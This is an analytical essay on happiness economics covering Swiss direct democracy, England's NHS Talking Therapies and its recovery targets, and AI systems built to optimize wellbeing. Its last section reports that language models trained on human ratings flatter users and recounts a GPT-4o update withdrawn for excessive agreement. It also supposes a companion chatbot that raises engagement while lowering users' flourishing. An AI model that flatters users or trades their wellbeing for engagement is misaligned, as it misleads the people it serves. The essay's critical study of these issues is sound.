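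### Choosing rules instead of policies

Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, take their framework from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who in 1962 analysed constitutions as agreements among citizens. In this framework, people first agree on general rules, such as who may vote and which taxes need a referendum, and then pursue their own interests within those rules. Rules are easier to agree on than policies because people don't know how a rule that lasts for decades will affect them. Economists call this the veil of uncertainty. A person may be in the majority on one issue and in the minority on the next, so she has reason to want rules she could accept in either position.

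Layard asks which tax rate would make people happiest. Frey and Stutzer would ask which ways of deciding on taxes, such as local control or referendums, produce results people are content with. Researchers can help by comparing the satisfaction of people who live under different rules.

Citizens could also use the research to protect themselves from their own mistakes. Frey and Stutzer report that people overestimate the satisfaction they will get from material goods and underestimate the satisfaction they will get from time with friends and relatives. Layard would correct such a mistake with a tax. Frey and Stutzer would tell people about it, and voters might then choose a legal limit on working hours. People might work less under either policy, but under the second they would have had a say in the limit.

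Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, also accepts calculations of wellbeing per pound as a practical aid, but he rejects letting a formula make the decision. He thinks mistakes do less damage if the evidence has to withstand political argument before it affects policy. On compulsory schooling, for example, Frijters and colleagues list a small loss of life satisfaction from an extra year, but Stutzer notes that an earlier study of the same British reform found a gain. If a formula made the decision, whoever picked the study would also decide whether pupils may leave school, whereas in a debate their opponents could cite the other study.

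### Citizens as "metric stations"

Frey and Stutzer object that maximizing happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations": people would only report how happy they are, and officials would decide everything else. But people care about how a government decides as well as what it decides, and the wellbeing they get from the process is called procedural utility. Frey and Stutzer trace it to the needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. A tenant who helped choose the site of a park may be more satisfied than one who got the same park from officials.

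It would be wrong to conclude that life satisfaction scores leave out procedural utility. Frey and Stutzer themselves count it as an advantage of happiness measures that they can capture it. If having a say makes Anna more satisfied with her life, her score rises and the gain counts as WELLBYs. The wellbeing-per-pound rule misses procedural utility for another reason. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

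s = o + p

where o depends on outcomes and p on how the government decides. When officials compare parks with therapy, they estimate what each would add to o. They would make the decision in the same way whichever won, so p drops out of the comparison. But p may fall if the government replaces public debate with the rule in the first place.

In the invented example, parks produce 10,000 WELLBYs and therapy 8,000. Suppose that 200,000 residents vote on how to spend the £6 million and choose therapy. If having the vote makes each of them 0.02 points more satisfied for a year, it adds 4,000 WELLBYs. The total is then 12,000, which is more than officials would produce by choosing parks themselves. Someone who consistently maximizes happiness would therefore let the residents vote. Procedural utility is compatible with maximizing happiness, but it is an argument against leaving the decision to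 officials, and the strength of that argument depends on the size of the effect.

### Happiness and direct democracy in Switzerland

Switzerland is a good place to look for such an effect, because its 26 cantons give citizens different powers to propose and block laws. Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored each canton from 1 to 6 on citizens' rights to propose constitutional changes, propose changes to laws, force a vote on new laws, and force a vote on new spending. A canton scores higher if, for instance, citizens need fewer signatures or have longer to collect them. Geneva had the lowest score, 1.75, and Basel Land the highest, 5.69.

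They combined this index with a 1992 survey, designed for research on poverty, in which 6,134 residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2. With income, employment, age, education and other characteristics held constant, satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher for each extra point on the index, and the share of people who answered 10 was 2.8 percentage points higher. That makes a difference of 0.46 points between Geneva and Basel Land. The gap between employed and unemployed people in the same survey was much larger, at 1.57 points, but the difference between cantons applies to everyone. In a canton of 100,000 people it would amount to 46,000 WELLBYs a year, more than four times what the parks produce.

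The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because everyone in a canton has the same index score, so the study in effect compares 26 places. Frey and Stutzer allow for this, and the result remains statistically significant. It also holds when they leave out any one canton. They argue that happiness didn't cause the rights, since citizens began to win them in the nineteenth century, in a struggle against parliaments and industrial interests. The argument is convincing on that point, but some older cultural difference could still explain both the rights and the happiness.

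Direct democracy could make people happier through better policies or through procedural utility. Fischer (2005), in *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, suggests that policies might improve because the threat of a referendum may keep politicians closer to what the typical voter wants. To separate the two effects, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live with the results of referendums but can't vote in them. An extra point on the index was associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the share of fully satisfied people among 5,391 citizens, but only 1.0 among 743 foreigners. If the foreigners' gain reflects better policies alone, the remaining 2.4 points, about 70 per cent of the citizens' gain, are procedural utility.

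This comparison can't support such a precise conclusion. The difference between citizens and foreigners isn't statistically significant, even by the study's lenient 10 per cent standard. Foreigners may also gain less from the policies themselves, because voters choose policies that suit their own needs. If the citizens of a canton prefer lower taxes to free language classes, a newcomer who needs the classes is worse off for reasons unrelated to the pleasure of voting.

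A better test comes from an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, which Stutzer describes. Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods led to similar projects, so better projects can't explain much of the difference in how villagers felt. Those who could vote directly were much more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more and were more likely to think it fair. However, the villagers were rating a project rather than their lives, so nobody can convert their answers into WELLBYs.

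### What the reanalysis leaves

German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French- and Italian-speaking ones, as Swissinfo, a Swiss public news service, points out. If German speakers are more satisfied for some other reason, or just give higher scores in surveys, direct democracy will seem to make people happy.

Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, repeated the analysis with newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and took account of language and religion. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language, and no effect within language groups.

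Frey and Stutzer did account for language. In the 1992 data, people in French-speaking cantons were less satisfied, but most of that gap disappeared when the model included the index of direct democracy, which remained significant. They concluded that weaker political rights explained much of the lower satisfaction there. But rights and language overlap so much that 26 cantons are too few to separate their effects reliably. The comparison within language groups avoids this overlap and showed no effect. That counts against Frey and Stutzer, though with even fewer cantons in each group, the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

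Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also found very little evidence of a robust link. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect of referendums on happiness disappears once the analysis accounts for people's satisfaction with democracy. This does not rule out an effect, because if referendums make people happier by making them more satisfied with democracy, holding that satisfaction constant removes the effect the researchers are looking for. Her better reason for doubt is that politics is of secondary importance in most people's lives.

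The Swiss evidence is therefore a correlation in one survey that later studies did not confirm. Together, the Swiss evidence and the Indonesian experiment make it plausible that people like to have a say, but not that a more democratic constitution would noticeably raise their life satisfaction. Stutzer still cited the canton study in 2019 as evidence of procedural utility.

### The charge of technocracy

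Involving citizens can be argued for whether or not it makes them happier. In *Happiness economics as technocracy*, Singh and Alexandrova (2020) reject three assumptions they find in the proposal by Frijters and colleagues: that policy should rest on facts about what raises overall happiness, that experts at the centre should run it, and that only people who don't value happiness could have credible objections. They want wellbeing policy to recognize several values, vary with local circumstances and involve the public.

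*Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) develops the argument. Economists may know better than Anna how to raise a score, but somebody first has to decide what counts as wellbeing, and Anna has her own knowledge of that. Fabian and colleagues also doubt that officials can use a central list of effects to predict what will work in a particular town. The benefit of seeing a doctor depends on the number of hospital beds and on how the government regulates medicines. Stutzer gives a similar example. Reducing the stigma of unemployment would make unemployed people less miserable, but the stigma may also keep people looking for jobs, and so keep generous benefits affordable.

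The alternative is to design measures with the people whose wellbeing is being measured. Fabian, Alexandrova and a colleague did this with the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us and people in financial hardship. They began with a broad survey to find the main issues, which a working group then discussed in depth. They gathered comments from others with a stake in the result at a workshop, then ran a second broad survey to test whether the result represented more than the group's views.

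One participant questioned whether life satisfaction was a suitable measure. She said she had once thought domestic abuse was normal and therefore nothing to be dissatisfied about. She was making Sen's objection from her own experience, and a satisfaction score would not have revealed this. The charity's staff added that a long questionnaire would put off people who urgently need help, a practical point that academics might have missed.

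Such measures are hard to compare. Indigenous groups who worked with other researchers included the quality of recent fishing at local water holes. This matters to them, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide whether to spend £6 million there or on debt advice in Leeds. Fabian and colleagues suggest building a national index from the items that recur in local ones, but that would probably exclude items as specific to one place as the fishing.

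Participation can also be mostly for show. When the ONS asked the British public in 2010 and 2011 what mattered to them, people could explain in their own words what wellbeing meant. According to research that Fabian and colleagues cite, the ONS based its results on the tick-box answers and almost entirely ignored the written ones.

Frijters and colleagues replied to their critics in the same 2020 issue of *Behavioural Public Policy* as Singh and Alexandrova's article. Their original proposal already lets citizens rate their own lives, elected politicians set the budget, and anyone with a better study challenge an estimate. These rules do protect citizens against arbitrary officials. But Ruth, who looks after her mother, can't produce a study, and she had no say in which question officials use to judge her life.

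Frijters and colleagues could add that ministries already rely on cost-benefit analyses that few citizens read, so measuring benefits in WELLBYs instead of pounds would not make government any more technocratic. Fabian and colleagues would agree, but they regard this as a missed opportunity because they hoped wellbeing policy would change who makes decisions, not just how benefits are measured.

### Which decisions suit which approach

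A problem with Frey and Stutzer's alternative is that choosing institutions by their effect on happiness still treats happiness as the standard. Suppose a better study found that referendums lower life satisfaction by 0.05 points. The Swiss should keep referendums only if something besides happiness justifies them. If the Swiss should abolish them instead, Frey and Stutzer are still maximizing happiness, but through constitutions instead of parks, and with much weaker evidence than a trial of therapy can provide.

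Frey and Stutzer can accept the second answer, since they think that political authority rests on citizens' agreement and that happiness may not be people's ultimate goal. This is consistent, but it gives happiness research a modest role in choosing a constitution. It also relies on people agreeing to rules without knowing how those rules will affect them, which rarely happens. In 1959 Swiss men, who knew which side of the rule they would be on, voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. Women did not gain that right until 1971.

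A parliament that rejects the wellbeing-per-pound rule still has to allocate the same £6 million among the same three programmes. If it decides by argument alone, 200,000 park users may well prevail over 8,000 depressed patients, who are less likely to vote or organize. Estimates in WELLBYs would give the patients' advocates evidence to use, particularly if they showed how low the patients' scores were to begin with.

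Fabian and colleagues offer three criteria for deciding when to involve citizens directly. The first is scale, since participation is easier in a town's decisions than in defence policy or national statistics. The second is whether the decision is important enough to justify the time and money. They mention Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped resolve the dispute over the constitutional ban on abortion. The third is whether individual and collective interests diverge, in which case they think people need to deliberate and compromise.

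The third criterion is the least convincing. Residents who meet to discuss new housing may agree to block it, and the families who would have moved in are not at the meeting. Fabian and colleagues recognize the problem and hope that talking to experts and others will change the residents' minds. A WELLBY calculation could at least include those families' wellbeing.

Calculation is most useful when people agree on a programme's purpose but disagree about what works. A trial can compare two designs for a therapy service, for example, and a citizens' assembly would add little. Deliberation suits decisions where the purpose is in dispute, such as whether a county should help people like Ruth to care for their parents at home or pay for more places in care homes. Spending £150,000 on an assembly would be reasonable for a decision of that kind, but not for choosing the site of a £50,000 playground.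 Voting rights should not depend on satisfaction scores, because a group's claim to the vote is no weaker if its members are content without it.

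## England's talking therapies programme as a test case

The therapy scheme in the invented example has a real counterpart in England, where a national service has offered free psychological therapy for anxiety and depression since 2008. Richard Layard campaigned for the service and helped design it, and it now starts treating more than a million people a year. Probably no other large policy owes so much to happiness economics, so it is a good case for comparing what the economists promised with what happened.

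### A treatment that would pay for itself

In his 2005 book, Layard called mental illness probably the largest cause of misery in Western societies. By then he had met the clinical psychologist David Clark, known for treating anxiety with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to test and change the thoughts that keep them anxious or depressed. (The economist Andrew Clark, who studied the causes of misery with Layard, is someone else.) In June 2006, Layard, David Clark and seven colleagues published *The Depression Report* through the Centre for Economic Performance.

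They reported that about 6 million adults in Britain had depression or an anxiety disorder and that only a quarter were getting any treatment, mostly pills from a family doctor. NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for the health service, already recommended offering CBT for all but mild or recent cases. But there were too few therapists, and patients typically waited nine months or more.

Layard's group described the suffering at length, but they also promised the Treasury that ending it would be free:

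cost of a course of CBT = £750

extra time free of depression = 12 months

extra time in work = nearly 2 months

saving = nearly 2 × £750 = nearly £1,500

The £750 in the last line is what the government paid in benefits and lost in taxes for each month someone spent on incapacity benefit. A patient who worked one extra month would therefore cover the cost of her treatment.

This calculation treats every extra month of work as a month off incapacity benefit. By the group's own figures, about 1 million of the 6 million people with mental illness were on incapacity benefit because of it. If patients were typical of the 6 million, an average saving of two months would require all 1 million claimants to work for the whole extra year, which was unlikely even with very good therapy.

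The group made a better argument in a footnote, where they estimated that CBT cost about £4,000 per quality-adjusted life year. NICE usually approved treatments for physical illness that cost less than about £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, so on that estimate therapy was well worth buying even if nobody went back to work.

They asked for 10,000 new therapists by 2013, working in 250 local teams and treating 800,000 people a year at a cost of £600 million. In a later cost-benefit paper with the economist Guy Mayraz, Layard, Clark and Knapp estimated that about 8,000 therapists would be needed over six years.

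### Doncaster, Newham and the national launch

When the pamphlet came out, BBC News reported that the Department of Health planned to test the group's calculations in two pilot schemes. The pilots opened later that year in Doncaster, in northern England, and Newham, in east London. Doncaster relied heavily on guided self-help, much of it by telephone, while Newham gave more patients face-to-face CBT.

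David Clark, Layard and colleagues published an evaluation of the first 13 months in 2009. Among patients who attended at least twice, 55 per cent had recovered by the time they left, and 5 per cent of those treated had improved their employment status. The patients who answered a follow-up about ten months later had mostly kept their gains. The evaluation had no untreated control group, so it couldn't show how many would have recovered or found work anyway.

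Clara Mukuria and colleagues compared Doncaster with similar places that had no pilot. In 2013 they reported that Doncaster's patients gained only slightly more health than patients in the other places, at a cost of £29,500 per quality-adjusted life year on their main measure and about £17,000 on another. They concluded that the service was probably cost-effective by NICE's standards, but that this was very uncertain. Even the lower figure is four times what Layard's group had estimated.

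Without waiting for either study, ministers announced a national programme in October 2007, Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, with funding that would rise to £173 million a year. It began in 2008. They wanted it to treat 900,000 people in its first three years and get 25,000 of them, or one in 36, off sick pay and benefits. The government evidently expected a much smaller effect on employment than Layard's group had promised. In January 2023 the health service renamed the programme NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression.

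### How the service decides that someone has recovered

Under stepped care, most patients with mild or moderate symptoms begin with a low-intensity treatment, such as a guided self-help book, and move on to a more intensive one if they need it. In an example from NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25*, a patient has three appointments using a self-help book and then three of CBT, and the statistics count all six as one course of treatment.

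Patients fill in two questionnaires at every session. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks they have had nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 or more makes someone a clinical case. The GAD-7 asks seven similar questions about anxiety, with a maximum of 21 and a threshold of 8. (For some conditions, such as social anxiety, therapists use a specialized questionnaire instead of the GAD-7.)

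A patient has recovered if she was above the threshold on at least one questionnaire at the start and is below it on both at the end. The recovery rate is

R ÷ (F − N)

where F is the number who finished treatment, N is the number of those who were never clinical cases, and R is the number who recovered. In March 2026, according to NHS England, that was 28,245 ÷ (57,590 − 2,448), or 51.2 per cent. The national target is 50 per cent.

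This rate counts how many people cross a threshold and ignores how much each person improves. If Anna's depression score falls from 10 to 9 and her anxiety was always mild, she counts as recovered. If Ben's falls from 25 to 11, he doesn't, although he has improved far more. The service therefore also reports reliable improvement, which is a change too large to be measurement error (6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7), and reliable recovery, which requires both recovery and reliable improvement. Ben counts as reliably improved, but Anna's recovery doesn't count as reliable.

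### What happens to 1,000 referrals

The latest annual figures are in NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). The service received 1.81 million referrals between April 2025 and March 2026, and 1.17 million started treatment. A total of 674,683 finished, and 50.1 per cent of those who had begun as clinical cases recovered. Scaled down to 1,000 referrals, and using the March figures for the share of finishers who were never clinical cases, the results look like this:

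| Stage | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Referred | 1,000 |
| Started treatment | 646 |
| Finished treatment | 373 |
| Finished, having begun as a clinical case | 357 |
| Recovered | 179 |

Fewer than one in five referrals end in a recorded recovery, and only 28 per cent of those who start treatment recover. The annual counts don't all follow the same people, since someone who finishes in April may have started the year before, but the figures for a single month are similar. In December 2025, NHS England counted 140,267 referrals that ended for any reason and 22,262 reliable recoveries, or 15.9 per cent.

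Calling the other 821 failures would be unfair, because some had asked for a service that didn't suit them, some felt better before treatment began, and others, like Ben, improved a great deal without meeting the threshold for recovery. But nobody knows how most of those who left early are doing, and the headline rate excludes them.

The 373 needed to attend only two treatment sessions before leaving to count as having "finished", according to PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* (2023). The average was 8.6 sessions, whereas Layard's group had based its predictions on a course of up to sixteen weekly hours of CBT.

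The programme has come close to the proposed level of access. More than the proposed 800,000 people start treatment each year, but fewer than 800,000 finish. Of those who finish, 89 per cent had their first treatment session within six weeks.

### How many would have recovered anyway?

Layard's group predicted that 50 of every 100 people who attended would lose their symptoms "over and above those who would have done so anyway". An official recovery rate of 50 per cent falls short of that, because it includes people who would have recovered without help. Many people seek help when they feel at their worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the therapist does.

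In 2013 Harvey Whiteford and colleagues combined studies of people with untreated depression, including patients on waiting lists, and estimated that 23 per cent recover within three months and 32 per cent within six. In their evaluation of the pilots, David Clark and Layard pointed out that most of their patients had been ill for more than six months, and that people who have been ill that long are less likely to recover without treatment in the next few months. This is a fair point, but some of these patients would probably still have recovered without treatment.

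Randomized trials account for natural recovery because it happens in both the therapy group and the comparison group. In 2021, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 228 trials of therapies for depression. About two months after the trials began, symptoms had at least halved for 41 per cent of patients in therapy, 17 per cent of those receiving their usual care and 16 per cent of those on a waiting list. Comparisons with waiting lists may exaggerate the benefit of therapy, since people promised treatment may put off doing anything else about their problems, but the comparison with usual care gives nearly the same result.

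These trials tested therapies, often under better conditions than a busy public service can offer. The closest thing to a trial of the English service took place in Norway, which had copied it. Marit Knapstad and colleagues randomly assigned people to the new service or to usual care. They found in 2020 that 58.5 per cent of those assigned to the new service had reliably recovered after six months, compared with 31.9 per cent of those assigned to usual care.

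Both comparisons suggest that therapy produces about 25 more recoveries or large improvements for every 100 patients. That is a substantial effect for a common and painful illness, but about half of what Layard's group told the public to expect.

Some critics think the true effect is much smaller. The psychologist Mike Scott argues in *Thanks, but no thanks* (2024) that people who complete treatment in the English service do no better than patients on a placebo. He obtained unpublished data on the service through a freedom of information request, but his claim still compares its patients with people in other studies, who may have been more or less ill to begin with. The Norwegian trial is better evidence because it assigned patients at random, though it compared therapy with usual care rather than a placebo.

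It's also unclear how long the gains last. English services have no duty to follow patients up, and several said, when asked, that they don't. Paul Atkinson, a psychotherapist who gives free therapy in east London, told PoliticsHome that he suspected the results after six months would be "pretty awful". There is some evidence for this. Shehzad Ali and colleagues reported in 2017 that, of 439 patients whose symptoms had lifted after low-intensity CBT, 53 per cent relapsed within a year. Layard's group had claimed that people who recover with CBT are much less likely to relapse than people who only take pills. That may be true of a full course of CBT, but many patients in the service don't get one.

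### Did people go back to work?

*The impact of NHS Talking Therapies on monthly employee pay* (Office for National Statistics, 2024) is the best evidence on the programme's promise about work. The study linked the therapy records of 842,127 people aged 25 to 60 to their tax records and followed them for up to seven years. About 593,000 had completed their scheduled treatment, and the other 249,000 had refused it or dropped out. The study weighted the two groups to make them more alike, then compared how each group's employment and pay had changed from the year before therapy.

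Completing treatment raised the chance of having a paid job, with the effect peaking at 1.5 percentage points in the seventh year. It also raised average pay, with the effect peaking at £17 a month in the second year. People who were looking for work when they started treatment gained more, up to 3.1 percentage points in employment and £63 a month in pay.

*The Depression Report*'s arithmetic can be repeated with these numbers. If the 1.5-point gain had applied in every month for seven years, the average patient would have worked

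0.015 × 84 = 1.26 extra months

Layard's group had promised nearly two extra months of work from a single year free of depression. At the group's figure of £750 a month, 1.26 months is worth £945, so the treatment could still pay for itself, but only after five and a half years and only if each month of work saved a month of benefits. This calculation is generous because it uses the largest yearly effect throughout, but it leaves out savings elsewhere in the health service, such as fewer visits to the doctor.

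The study's comparison between people who finished therapy and people who dropped out could err in either direction. People who drop out have often had some therapy, which would make the effect look too small. But people who keep every appointment may also be better at keeping a job, which would make it look too large. The study also compares each person with herself over time, which removes only what stays constant about her, such as her schooling. This can't account for natural recovery, which is a change, although *The effect of adult psychological therapies on employment and earnings*, the academic version of the study, describes it as a way to do so. Only the comparison with people who dropped out can allow for natural recovery, and some of them may have left because they had recovered.

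Layard's group had also wanted an employment adviser in every team, and the service began piloting advisers in 2018. To measure what advisers add to therapy, two further studies matched patients who saw one with similar patients in areas without advisers. Among people out of work, those who saw an adviser were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a job three years later and earned £105 a month more, according to the Office for National Statistics' *The impact of employment advisors in NHS Talking Therapies on employee earnings* (2026). They were also 2.7 percentage points less likely to be on benefits, according to the office's *The impact of employment advisors in NHS Talking Therapies on benefits receipt* (2026).

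Among people who already had jobs and were working, however, those who saw an adviser did worse. They were 3.7 percentage points less likely to be employed after three years, earned £160 a month less, and were 4.2 points more likely to receive benefits. They probably went to an adviser because they were already in trouble at work, which the researchers couldn't observe. An hour or two of careers advice is unlikely to have done this much harm. Similarly, unemployed people who chose to see an adviser may have been keener than others to find a job, so some of their success may not be due to the advice. Only 8.3 per cent of patients saw an adviser where one was available, so those who did could easily have differed from the rest in these ways.

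### Pressure to reach 50 per cent

Goodhart's law applies to official targets like the recovery target. Elizabeth Cotton, a researcher and psychotherapist, complained to PoliticsHome that leaving out patients who drop out makes the service look better than it is, and that staff were under growing pressure to reach targets. Her first complaint is right about the 273 in every 1,000 who start but don't finish, but it doesn't apply to people who leave after the second session, because the official rate includes them.

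A therapist could help her service reach the target without lying. She knows each patient's score every week, and the last score determines whether he counts as recovered. If his score moves between 8 and 12, she can discharge him in a week when it is 9. A manager could do more by favouring people who are only just ill enough to count.

The waiting-time target may already have had this kind of effect, because it covers only the wait for the first treatment session. In 2021/22 patients waited an average of 21 days for their first session and then another 50 days for their second. The target gives services a reason to see new patients quickly and make them wait afterwards, though a shortage of therapists could also produce this pattern.

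Beyond this, there is little documented gaming. The critics describe pressure and missing information, but they don't point to falsified scores, and there seems to have been no audit like the one that found English ambulance services "correcting" their response times. A national recovery rate of 50.1 per cent, just above the target, doesn't prove gaming either. Researchers could look for gaming in the records by checking whether unusually many patients leave with a score of exactly 9, and whether they leave soon after first reaching it. An independent survey six months after patients leave would be a better test, since therapists couldn't choose its date.

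David Clark's main reply to critics of the figures is that hardly any other mental health service has such figures. According to OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records, the service has scores from before and after treatment for 98 per cent of patients. Services that collect scores only at the end of treatment tend to miss patients who did badly, and in the pilots the patients who skipped the final questionnaire had improved less. In 2018 Clark and colleagues used the published results to show that areas with shorter waits, fewer missed appointments and more sessions per patient did better, which gives managers useful ways to respond to low scores. This is a good defence of collecting and publishing the scores, but it doesn't show that the average service causes the recoveries it records.

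### Therapy without the savings

If therapy had paid for itself as promised, we could learn almost nothing about happiness policy from its adoption, because a finance minister who cared only about the budget would have funded it too. Now that the savings look smaller and slower to arrive, the case for the service has to depend more on its benefits to patients.

That case is still fairly strong. Suppose a course costs £1,200 (roughly £750 in 2006, adjusted for inflation), one patient in four recovers because of it, and each extra recovery is worth the 0.71 points on the list by Frijters and colleagues for one year. The average patient then gains 0.18 WELLBYs, at about £6,800 per WELLBY. The Treasury's standard value for a WELLBY is £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the service would be worth paying for even without any savings. If the extra recoveries last only six months, the cost per WELLBY doubles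 to about £13,500 and the decision is close. This estimate ignores patients who improve without recovering and the cost of those who drop out. The service could make it much more reliable by asking patients how satisfied they are with their lives before treatment and a year later.

Few of the objections about neutrality and pacification apply to a service that treats people who ask for help. Anyone can request treatment online without seeing a doctor first. In his 2009 lecture, Layard compared happiness policy to university policy, which lets people study without forcing them to, and the comparison suits therapy very well.

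Some of the worry about pacification remains. A tenant's gloomy thoughts about her damp flat may be accurate, and Atkinson complains that the health service pays too little attention to how patients live. Layard's group had anticipated this. Their plan gave each team a benefits adviser, a housing adviser and someone to help with work, so a team could treat the tenant's depression and also help her get the flat repaired.

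Waiting for people to ask for help also misses those who expect little. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies completely changed my life* reports that 58 per cent of more than 2,000 adults surveyed said they delay seeking help for anxiety conditions because they think their problems are "not serious enough". In February 2026 the NHS began a campaign to persuade such people to come forward.

The programme is good evidence that happiness research can draw attention to a neglected problem. By the group's count, which included addictions, depression and anxiety accounted for a third of all disability but received only about 2 per cent of health spending. Studies of what makes people miserable made that gap look indefensible, and clinical trials showed how to treat these conditions.

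But nobody had to accept the wellbeing-per-pound rule to set the service up. NICE had already recommended the treatment on medical grounds, the service's target is a fall in symptoms, and the money came from a growing health budget, so ministers didn't have to take it from parks or pensions. Layard's wider proposal would face a much harder test if a government closed a popular programme because therapy produced more WELLBYs for the same money, and then had to defend that decision to the people who had used it.

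## AI systems that optimize a measure of human flourishing

A government that wants people to be more satisfied has to work through parks, clinics and schools. AI systems such as ChatGPT talk to people directly, and many users ask them for advice about health, work and relationships. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) put the number of monthly users of such systems at more than a billion. They and others want developers to build AI that improves people's lives, and some want to judge that AI by a measure of wellbeing.

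Developers already know how to train an AI system to maximize a score. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. People or other models then rate its answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers that rate highly more likely. They call the score that guides this adjustment the reward. If the reward were a measure of users' wellbeing, the model would learn to maximize that measure, much as Layard wants governments to.

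### What the proposals would change

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Laukkonen and colleagues, who work at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, think it has concentrated on preventing harm. They want AI also to support flourishing, which is broader than satisfaction and includes health, character, meaning and close relationships. But they warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize, because people should direct their own lives. One user might choose a system that simply follows instructions, while another might choose one that reminds her of her long-term goals when she is about to act against them. Their approach is closer to promoting wellbeing as citizens themselves define it than to Layard's proposal. It doesn't settle what the system should do when its estimate of a person's long-term good conflicts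 with what she says she wants.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, rely more on numbers. They define flourishing, F, as a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and they judge an AI project by

return on flourishing = change in F ÷ resources invested

This has the same form as the wellbeing-per-pound rule, and they make the comparison themselves. They call WELLBYs an important advance, but object that a single satisfaction score can hide a decline in one part of people's lives. They would therefore normally approve a project only if it meets five conditions:

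- its return is positive;
- no kind of wellbeing falls below an agreed threshold;
- no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result survives changes in the weights and assumptions;
- no feasible alternative does better.

In one invented example, a company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy and financial security, so the company has to redesign the project before expanding it.

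Ruan and colleagues also write down an objective for the AI system itself:

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant. The five conditions don't appear in this formula. Suppose a companion chatbot can get users to spend more time with it in a way that raises Π by 10 and lowers F by 6. With both weights at 0.5, R rises by 2 and the system does it. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.8, R falls by 2.8 and it doesn't. Even if only F counted, a gain in users' mood could outweigh damage to their friendships. Ruan and colleagues say that their method is not ready to serve as a reward, and that nobody should maximize it without the safeguards. This is sensible, but it means that the formula describes a system they would not yet let anyone build.

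The Oxford Internet Institute wants to change the behaviour of companies instead of the reward. Under its proposal, the European Union would ask AI companies that want subsidies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and would then hold them to their predictions. Subsidies would include tax breaks, access to land and electricity, and lighter regulation. The benefits would come through bonds with other people, competence and autonomy, the needs to which Frey and Stutzer trace procedural utility. The proposal applies ordinary happiness policy to one industry. But companies would have a reason to overpromise, since they would get the subsidy before anyone could check their predictions.

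### How a model gets a flourishing score

Researchers have begun to score language models on human flourishing. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tested 28 models for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. They used 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many come from existing tests of subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, such as how to allocate retirement savings.

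Another language model, playing the part of an expert, grades the advice. It answers 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable, and each answer adds or subtracts points. Harmful advice loses 100. The total, x, can range from −103 to 32.5, and the advice scores

100 × x ÷ 32.5, or 0 if x is negative

A model then gets three marks for each area of life: the percentage of factual questions it answers correctly (O), the average score for its advice on that area (S), and the average score for how it handles that area in advice about something else (T), where the grader thinks it relevant. The score for the area is the geometric mean,

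(O × S × T)^(1/3)

OpenAI's model o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, for a combined score of 43. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores in all seven areas, and o3 had the highest, at 72. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a high score in one area couldn't hide a low score in another. But an ordinary average of o3's seven scores would have been 73, so using the geometric mean barely increased the penalty for its poor result on faith.

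The grades for advice also seem too high for weak models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, answered 23 per cent of the factual health questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, yet it scored 88 for its health advice. The much stronger o3 scored 92. Simple advice may not require much medical knowledge, but a kind tone and a tidy list of steps may also raise the scores.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations instead of single answers. One model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the conversation. The judge checks for one of 809 kinds of behaviour, such as helping a student to reason instead of doing her work for her. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent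 of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. Human experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3 per cent of the time.

These scores describe how models behave but don't measure the effects on the people who use them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which sets out a design code for chatbots, draws on sessions with more than 30 psychologists, but it doesn't claim that a single response that breaks the code harms a user.

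### When users approve of what harms them

User ratings are much easier to collect than evidence about people's lives. By 2023, researchers had shown that models trained on human ratings tend to flatter users, because raters often prefer agreement to accuracy. The same problem appeared on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because the model praised and agreed with users far too readily.

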